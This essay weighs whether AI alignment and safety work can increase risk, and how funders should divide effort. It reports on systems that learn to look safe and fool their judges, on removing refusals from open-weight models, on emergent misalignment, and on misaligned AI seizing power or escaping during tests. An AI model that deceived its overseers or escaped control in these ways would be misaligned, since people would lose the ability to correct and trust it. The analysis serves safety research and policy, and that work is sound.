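1. A system that understands the world well enough to cure diseases will also find ways to cause mass death. Nielsen calls a cheap and easy way to end humanity a "recipe for ruin".
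2. A careful company can train its own system to keep such recipes secret, but armies, open-source groups and criminals will build or adapt systems that don't.
3. Alignment makes AI easier to sell, which attracts money and brings superintelligence sooner.
4. Alignment does not protect society from the recipes, so it leaves people less time to prepare for them.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then helped start the current race towards superintelligence.

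Nielsen doesn't want uncontrolled AI, but he thinks people confuse controlling a system with being safe from it. He points out that safer matches alone can't prevent fires. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. He also thinks the market already pays for alignment, so an additional person would do more good working on governance, a slowdown or society's defences. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

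Byrnes replied that if a single system comes to dominate the world, the outcome depends entirely on whether it is aligned. Nielsen accepts that alignment would matter then, but still expects companies to supply enough of it. Other readers objected that an AI could kill everyone without discovering any new technology, for example if people had let robots run the infrastructure they depend on. Losing control of AI would then be dangerous in itself. One reader suggested aligning AI to a rule against developing technologies faster than institutions can cope with them, but this would not restrain a rival system that lacked the rule.

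The best reply to Nielsen's objection is that the market pays mainly for alignment that customers can see, such as good manners, and much less for research into hidden deception. That research also does less to increase sales, so the objection applies much better to work on manners.

The harm from this acceleration also depends on what people would do with the extra time. Suppose each year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Alignment work that brings superintelligence forward by six months then raises that chance by 1 point, and is worth doing if it lowers the risk of losing control by more than that. If a year of preparation lowered the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, the same work would have to lower the risk of losing control by more than 5. Nielsen fears that governance is improving much more slowly than technology, which makes preparation more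 urgent but also means a six-month delay would achieve less.

### The doomed climber

Safety work might also make the eventual disaster bigger. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper published in 2025, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

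1. A serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because these precautions don't obviously make the equipment more dangerous later.

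As in the earlier calculation of risk over time, the first premise holds if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is about 19 per cent. Safety work that achieved this would reduce the expected damage unless it also made the failure more than five times as bad.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if AI helps with defence as much as with attack, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. In a separate exchange, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also question whether alignment can save humanity, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours. These are reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't make failure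 certain.

The second premise is weaker if damage has an upper limit. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Likewise, if AI could already kill everyone, delaying its failure would not make the worst case any worse. Better defences could even make a later failure less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues accept some defences, such as an antiviral drug against a known threat. They also imagine fixing handles to the cliff, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall.

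The third premise doesn't hold for some safety measures, because they stop AI from becoming more powerful. A commenter in *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that the central measure safety advocates want is a pause or halt. A test has a similar effect on a smaller scale if its results lead a company to shelve a model.

The third premise also overlooks other developers. If a careless developer will cause an early disaster whatever anyone else does, helping a careful one doesn't postpone the first failure. So a critic can't claim both that safety work changes nothing and that it makes the first failure worse.

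Total harm may also be a better measure than the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, doing so raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that we should save the village, but they think AI is a harder case because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

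This is the most persuasive part of their argument, since the attack on Hugging Face gave people a warning without killing anyone. But nobody can ensure that the first failure will be small, and withholding safeguards in the hope of a useful warning might lead to a pandemic instead.

### Four ways for alignment to backfire

Guest and colleagues describe four problems that could make alignment work increase large-scale risks, and suggest remedies for each.

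| Problem | What goes wrong | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | The work advances dangerous abilities more than safeguards | Fund work that mainly reduces risk, ask outside experts to criticise it, and consider sharing sensitive findings only with safety researchers |
| False sense of security | People think a system, or AI in general, is safer than it is | Use outside auditors, state whether a method should work on stronger models, and keep the ability to withdraw a system |
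| Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for society | License risky systems, limit who can build them, and guard the weights |
| Bad principal | The system serves someone with harmful aims | Keep large computing clusters and powerful models from malicious actors, punish misuse, and strengthen society's defences |

The relative progress problem covers much of Nielsen's complaint. Guest and colleagues add that researchers may present ordinary AI development as safety work to get funding, and that talk of AI's dangers can make people want to build it. Worries about AI risk played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

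*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a 2022 paper on catastrophic risk, gives truthfulness as an example of a safety goal that can also make models more capable in general. It asks researchers to report both effects so that others can judge whether the total risk has fallen. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that people often treat anything a safety team publishes as safety research. It recommends that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has advanced relative to general ability.

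A system can create a false sense of security by learning to look safe. Guest and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the human judges thought it had succeeded. A method that works on today's models but fails on stronger ones can also create false security. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to align its Bing chatbot better in 2023 may have been good for the world, because the chatbot's alarming behaviour drew attention to the problem and did little harm. Like Cappelen and colleagues, they see some value in a small early failure, but they call for better tests and more candour rather than less safety work.

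### Risk compensation

The dangerous valley is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risks because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe. A developer that gains *b* from releasing the system and would lose *l* in a catastrophe profits from release if

*p* < *b* ÷ *l*

For the world as a whole, with a gain of *B* and a loss of *L*, release is worthwhile only if

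*p* < *B* ÷ *L*

Suppose the developer gains $10 billion from releasing a system and can lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, while the world gains $20 billion and could lose $1 trillion. The developer will release the system if the risk is below 20 per cent, but the world benefits on average only if the risk is below 2 per cent. The valley is the range between these two values, where the developer will release the system even though the expected harm to the world exceeds the benefit.

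Safety work that stops too early can be worse than none. If it lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 15, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have kept back, and the world is $130 billion worse off on average. If the work continues until the risk is 1 per cent, the world gains $10 billion.

But this happens only if the safety work changes the developer's decision. A reckless developer who would have released the system at 30 per cent risk does half as much expected damage at 15 per cent. This objection to safety work is therefore weaker when more developers are reckless, as long as they adopt the improvement.

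The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lets users explore similar cases, such as one in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government about it. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, risk compensation can be worrying even without competition, but competition often makes it worse.

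*Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries deciding whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country isn't very capable, the lagging country holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Safety research that also helps the lagging country catch up could therefore remove a reason for restraint.

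Real people may respond more to their position in the race than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. If position matters more to developers than the level of risk, making AI safer will lead them to take fewer extra risks than the calculation above suggests. They will also be reckless more often than it suggests when nobody has made AI safer.

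### Can better alignment be easier to reverse?

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, proposes a more technical way alignment could backfire. To behave well, a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned. That may make it easier for an attacker to reverse the model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities. This would matter because, as the tampering experiments showed, a clumsy attack can leave a model with too little knowledge to be dangerous.

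Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions about how an AI should behave. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. But identifying bad answers on request isn't the same as adopting bad aims, and the test didn't show that alignment training had made the model easier to corrupt.

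The column also cites theoretical and experimental work that found better alignment can make prompts designed to mislead a model more effective. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained only to be helpful became substantially more misaligned than models with safety training when researchers rewarded both for giving wrong answers on narrow subjects. The researchers did not find this pattern in another set of experiments, so the effect of safety training may depend on how somebody tampers with the model.

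A method that improves a good model can do harm if someone applies it to a bad one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training that makes a model's behaviour more consistent. The researchers deliberately gave models faults, such as agreeing with users who were wrong. They found that this training can entrench misalignment, so a developer who uses it before checking for such faults may make them worse.

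Even if the paradox is real, it makes little difference to someone who holds the weights. Removing refusals already takes so little effort that halving it would hardly help an attacker, who wouldn't need to corrupt a model that had no safeguards. The paradox matters more for closed models, whose developers rely on alignment to resist users' tricks. Those developers therefore have a reason to add filters and monitoring, but not to leave out alignment.

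### Obedient AI and tyranny

Alignment can also do harm when it works and nobody reverses it. A dictator needs soldiers, informers and officials, who can disobey, lie or change sides. Stalin could never be sure his subordinates were loyal, and the East German secret police depended on informers who made mistakes. An AI system aligned with a ruler could do much of these people's work without disobeying or changing sides. Some critics call this the alignment trap, because research meant to keep AI under human control also strengthens whoever controls it. The research might also encourage a ruler to use AI if he had held back for fear that it would turn against him.

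Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, while an aligned one could help a person seize it. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the second danger, but they think some forms of alignment could reduce the first without increasing the second.

A simple calculation shows when alignment would still be worthwhile. Let *m* be the chance that a powerful AI is misaligned and takes over, and *u* the chance that its owner uses it to seize power if it is aligned. The chance of one disaster or the other is

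*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*

If *m* is 40 per cent and *u* is 30 per cent, the total is 58 per cent. Lowering *m* to 10 per cent reduces the total to 37 per cent, even though the owner is more likely to have an AI he can misuse. Alignment would cancel this benefit only if it made owners so much bolder that *u* rose above 53 per cent.

The calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad and assumes that somebody builds the AI either way. Someone could reach a different answer if they think a cruel dictatorship would be worse than extinction, or that fear of misalignment would stop developers from building the system. Defenders of alignment reply that such fears have done little to stop companies so far, and that without alignment the power would pass to the AI rather than disappear.

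Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models robust against misuse, and call good governance especially essential. They also recommend AI control, monitoring and limiting an AI in case it is hostile. An owner would get less from a controlled AI than from a loyal one, but control may still make him confident enough to use a system he doesn't trust.

### The work these arguments reach

The arguments apply to some kinds of safety work much more than others.

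| Kind of work | How it could backfire | How strong is the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | Increases sales and helps power-seeking owners | Strong |
| Training refusals | Makes products acceptable to the public, and others can remove it | Moderate |
| AI control | Lets developers use systems they would otherwise fear | Moderate |
| Testing for dangerous abilities or deception | Reassures people if the tests are poor | Weak if the tests are good |
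| Guarding weights | Concentrates power in the companies that hold them | Depends on who holds them |
| Strengthening defences outside AI companies | Could encourage developers to take more risks | Weak |
| Pausing development | Could let less careful developers catch up if only some pause | Weak if everyone pauses |

Nielsen's objection also applies, to some extent, to defensive work, because people increasingly use AI to do it. He admits that his own work on governance and defence probably strengthens the companies whose models he uses, and says he doesn't know how to avoid this.

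Guest and colleagues suggest that public funders favour research that reduces large-scale risks much more than it increases AI's usefulness. Their examples include ways to stop AI from seeking unnecessary power, detect unusual behaviour, and deliberately create small examples of misalignment to study. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the choice. The same project can do both good and harm. Research into how models work internally may help reveal deception, but it also inspired a design that lets models handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues think such side effects probably matter little, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They expect that funders who choose carefully can keep the four problems small enough for alignment work to do much more good than harm.

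## Which safety work keeps its value, and how should effort be divided?

Someone deciding what safety work to fund needs to know how much a little more of each kind would lower the total risk, whereas the futility argument is about whether careful developers can prevent a catastrophe by themselves.

### Two risks, one total

Let *m* be the chance that the leading developers lose control of their own systems, and *u* the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe if the leaders succeed. Humanity has to escape both, so the total risk is

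1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *u*)

Suppose *m* is 20 per cent and *u* is 30 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, and these only illustrate the method.

| Change | *m* | *u* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Halve *m* | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Halve *u* | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Halve both | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |

If alignment work lowers *m* by an amount *d*, the total falls by *d* × (1 − *u*). In this example, lowering *m* by 10 points lowers the total by only 7, because in 30 per cent of the cases where the leaders avoid a catastrophe, somebody else causes one. Bad actors therefore take away 30 per cent of the value of alignment work. They would take away all of it only if *u* were 1, meaning that a catastrophe from elsewhere was certain.

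Serious doubt alone does not make the work futile. Someone who thinks *u* is equally likely to be 30 per cent or 100 per cent should still expect the same work to lower the total by 3.5 points. But a pessimist would be almost right if *u* were 95 per cent, because the work would then lower the total by only half a point.

Similarly, lowering *u* by an amount *e* lowers the total by *e* × (1 − *m*), so progress on either risk makes work on the other more valuable. Halving both risks lowers the total by 20.5 points, whereas the gains from halving each alone add up to 19. The objection that alignment is no use without regulation is a good reason to do both.

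Reducing the larger of the two risks does somewhat more good than reducing the smaller by the same amount. The philosopher Adam Elga worked through a case in which people have a 90 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another. A small improvement against the larger danger does 10 per cent more good than an equal improvement against the smaller one. If the chance of surviving the larger danger is 80 per cent, the difference is about 24 per cent. Elga considers the difference modest when each risk is below 10 per cent. The number of percentage points a given effort can take off each risk will usually matter more.

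*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for closer scrutiny of what society gives up when it funds particular alignment methods. The two claims in its title have very different consequences for the value of alignment work. If nobody can solve alignment, *d* is zero and the work achieves nothing, whatever bad actors do. If alignment is solvable but not sufficient, *u* is above zero and the work is worth somewhat less.

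### When alignment changes both risks

The value of *d* × (1 − *u*) is correct only if *u* stays the same when the leaders get better at alignment. But *u* may fall if defenders use the aligned AI or careless developers copy the methods that worked. If halving *m* also lowered *u* from 30 to 25 per cent, the total would fall to 32.5 per cent instead of 37. Alignment work would then achieve nearly as much as halving *u* directly.

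It could also raise *u*, because an obedient system would obey anyone who stole it. Halving *m* would do no good if it raised *u* to about 38 per cent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious actors. These assessments could show which methods are most likely to raise *u*, though they would not produce a value for it.

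The formula leaves out the danger that a leading company's managers use an obedient system to seize power. If the chance of this is 10 per cent when everything else goes well, the total risk rises from 44 to about 50 per cent, and halving *m* lowers the total by 6.3 percentage points instead of 7.

### What lasts after others remove it

The main kinds of safety work differ in which of the three disasters they address. A malicious operator could remove a model's safeguards, a careless developer could lose control of a model, or an operator could order an obedient system to seize power.

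| Kind of work | Which case it addresses | Does it survive removal by others? | Does the benefit expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Malicious operator, while he can reach the model only through its developer | No | Within months, when an open-weight model catches up |
| Intent alignment | Careless developer, if he adopts it | Usually, because operators want obedient models, though clumsy fine-tuning can damage it | Only if the method fails on stronger models |
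| Tamper resistance | Malicious operator who needs specialised knowledge | For a while, because removal takes more time and skill | As attacks improve or the knowledge becomes easier to find |
| Weight security | Malicious operator or power-seeking thief | Yes, as long as outsiders never get the weights | When somebody publishes or trains an equally capable model |
| Defensive technology | All three, though it protects better against disease and hacking than against political power | Yes, because it is outside the model | Gradually, unless defenders keep improving it |
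| Governance | All three, depending on who enforces the rules | Yes, though people can evade the rules | As training gets cheaper, or if governments repeal the rules |

Refusals in closed models can be worth having even though their benefit is temporary. They keep a new model's abilities from many criminals until an open-weight model catches up, and defenders can use those months to repair software. The next closed model brings new abilities and new refusals, so the protection continues as long as people use the time each model provides.

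Defenders can harden computers or stockpile vaccines without knowing which of the three disasters they will face. Once they repair a software flaw, neither a criminal, a runaway system nor a dictator's hackers can exploit it. Alignment research keeps its value for a different reason: once researchers publish a method that works, a bad actor who ignores it can't stop other developers from using it.

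A funder should also ask who would otherwise pay for the work. Guest and colleagues warn that public money for alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful may replace what companies would have spent. If companies would have done 80 per cent of a project anyway, a grant for the whole project adds only the remaining 20 per cent. Guest and colleagues add that a funder with a large enough budget will run out of the most neglected projects to fund, and may then reasonably support some that companies partly want.

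### Is a later catastrophe better than an early one?

Weight security and most governance measures mainly delay the spread of dangerous models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued both for and against the value of such a delay in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the edited transcript of a September 2021 online chat.

In a preface to the transcript, he writes that if the leading groups cooperate and somebody else destroys the world a year later, that is still better than the world ending right away. He adds, "Maybe the horse will sing," referring to a fable in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, and reasons that a lot can happen in a year.

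But in the chat itself, an anonymous participant suggested using public fear to slow every AI project, and Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for "if we all die at the end". These remarks are less contradictory than they look, because the preface compares a later end with an immediate one and doesn't weigh the harm a campaign of fear could do. Yudkowsky thought such a campaign would use up goodwill, might lead a government to build AGI first, and might make it impossible to run a project that could use a breakthrough in alignment.

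We can estimate the value of delay by itself. If people alive today have another 40 years to live on average, delaying a certain extinction by one year gives them a fortieth of what preventing it would, or about as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. If we also count future generations, prevention is worth so much more that the extra year matters very little in comparison.

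If a catastrophe is otherwise certain, most of the value of a delay lies in the chance that people use it to find lasting protection. If they have a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, a one-year delay lowers the risk by 5 points, and a ten-year delay lowers it by about 40 points. If they have no chance, delay only postpones the catastrophe. Delay also does harm if people die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have cured.

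Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle was technical. He expected a rival to build AGI three months to two years after the first group, too soon for the first group to align a system powerful enough to stop the rival. A long lead would help the first group finish its alignment work, so he wanted developers to start keeping their research private early. He argued that if they waited until AGI was obviously close, most of what a rival needed would already be public, and the rival would need only three more months. He also expected a fourth group to go ahead even if the first three held back.

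He was speaking more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the four-month lag of open-weight models falls within his range. His pessimism depends heavily on how long alignment takes, which nobody knows. If developers can do most of the alignment work on weaker systems beforehand, even a short lead might be enough to finish the rest.

A developer has less to gain by waiting alone than if all developers waited together. In ordinary business, a company can postpone a risky investment to learn more before committing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI, concludes that the option to delay has no such protective value if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. A developer that waited would face the same danger from its rival's system and would also lose the benefits of being first.

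This result depends on the risks being equal. If one developer's system is much safer, it matters who moves first, and alignment work is what makes a system safer. Two rivals who both wait also avoid the problem, because neither can destroy the other in the meantime.

### What funders pay for

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly from a small base. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion.

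That total is rough because many of the figures are estimates, and the list counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. It also leaves out most of what governments and AI companies spend. But $1.85 billion is only about half of the $3.5 billion that one leading training run might have cost in mid-2026.

More than half of the expected money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures:

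| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | More than $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million by September |

The organisation therefore spent about $5.50 on the first area for every dollar on biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control. These grants mainly address *m*, although the first area also includes security, which lowers *u*.

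Other funders put more emphasis on *u*. Manifund gives the following estimates and priorities:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Resilience to biological and cyber attacks, model safety, and AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Preventing misuse, cooperation between AI systems, and AI welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | International cooperation, and safety and governance work in Asia and Europe |
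| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI, including through legal and technical limits |

Funders' announced plans may differ from the grants they make. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours measures such as certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI development and requiring off-switches. The fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for setting up inspections between rival AI companies, to reduce the risk of leaks and of AI systems escaping during tests.

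Research agendas have also moved towards *u*. Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 made society's resilience a separate priority, alongside assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them in use. They did so because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They largely agreed on which subjects mattered, but not on how to rank them.

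A ranking of dangers would not be enough to divide a budget. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. It did not ask whether each risk could be reduced, or at what cost. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, so their answers give no agreed value for *m* or *u*.

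### Why spending may still be too low

*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates how much an imaginary planner acting for everyone's good would pay to avoid existential risk from AI. Even with AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of the risk, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, which would be trillions of dollars worldwide.

The calculation compares a risky future with one in which the payments remove the risk. It shows that removing the risk would be extremely valuable, but not that the next billion dollars would remove much of it. Someone who thinks *d* is tiny could accept the calculation and still spend the money elsewhere.

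In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the more likely people think extinction is, the more impatient they become and the less incentive they have to spend on preventing it. In their model, having children partly offsets the prospect of one's own death, but not the prospect of human extinction.

This effect could be strong. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year from other causes, it will last about 99 more years on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, it will last about 9. Preventing one particular catastrophe this year therefore saves eleven times as many expected years when the risk from other causes is 1 per cent.

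The futility argument works in the same way, because a high *u* lowers the return on reducing *m*. It could also be partly self-fulfilling, if people who think lowering *u* is hopeless stop trying. Yudkowsky acknowledged this danger in his preface, writing that people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it.

### How the best division changes

The cost of reducing a risk can matter more than its size when deciding where to spend. Suppose *m* starts at 20 per cent and *u* at 30 per cent, and each halving of either costs the same. A funder should spend on *u* until it reaches 20 per cent, then divide the money equally between the two. But if halving *u* costs three times as much, all the money should go to *m* until it falls to 12.5 per cent. Real costs would probably rise as the easiest work ran out, which is another reason to spread the money.

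The number of actors matters even more. Suppose *m* is still 20 per cent and each actor outside the leading group has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows by how many percentage points two measures would lower the total risk.

| Other actors | *u* | Halving *m* | Halving the number of other actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.7 | 19.1 |
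| 500 | 99.3% | 0.07 | 6.0 |

With ten actors, alignment reduces total risk more than keeping dangerous models away from half of them. With a hundred, keeping the models away from half of them reduces risk five times as much as alignment does. With five hundred, neither is nearly enough, because even halving the number of actors leaves total risk at about 94 per cent. But if defences stopped 99 per cent of these actors' attempts, *u* would drop to about 5 per cent and halving *m* would cut total risk by 9.5 points. Strong defences can therefore make alignment worthwhile even when hundreds of actors have dangerous models.

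The length of the lead affects when work has to begin. Suppose defenders need two years to build factories that could quickly make vaccines against a new disease. If the leaders are four months ahead, defenders have to start 20 months before the first dangerous model exists. With a four-year lead, defenders could wait to see what the model can do and still finish in time.

A short lead therefore favours defences that people can begin now, alignment research on existing models, and work that lengthens the lead, such as guarding weights, provided other developers don't publish equally good models. With a longer lead, developers can spend more time studying the dangerous systems directly. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates.

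Funders can't move effort between these kinds of work just by moving money, since an expert in neural networks can't immediately negotiate a treaty or run a vaccine factory. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but argues that too few people can find and assess projects. A recruitment post has a reason to emphasise this shortage, but Coefficient Giving also describes staff time as the main limit on its own growth.

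Most useful AI safety activities have no significant project behind them, according to Coefficient Giving. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps in AI information security, in work on specifying how models should behave, and in policy advice for neglected countries. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* to find founders for new research, technologies and institutions. According to Manifund, the programme offers from $200,000 for an early idea to $200 million or more for an established organisation. A funder who wants to double spending on weight security may therefore first have to find someone to start an organisation.
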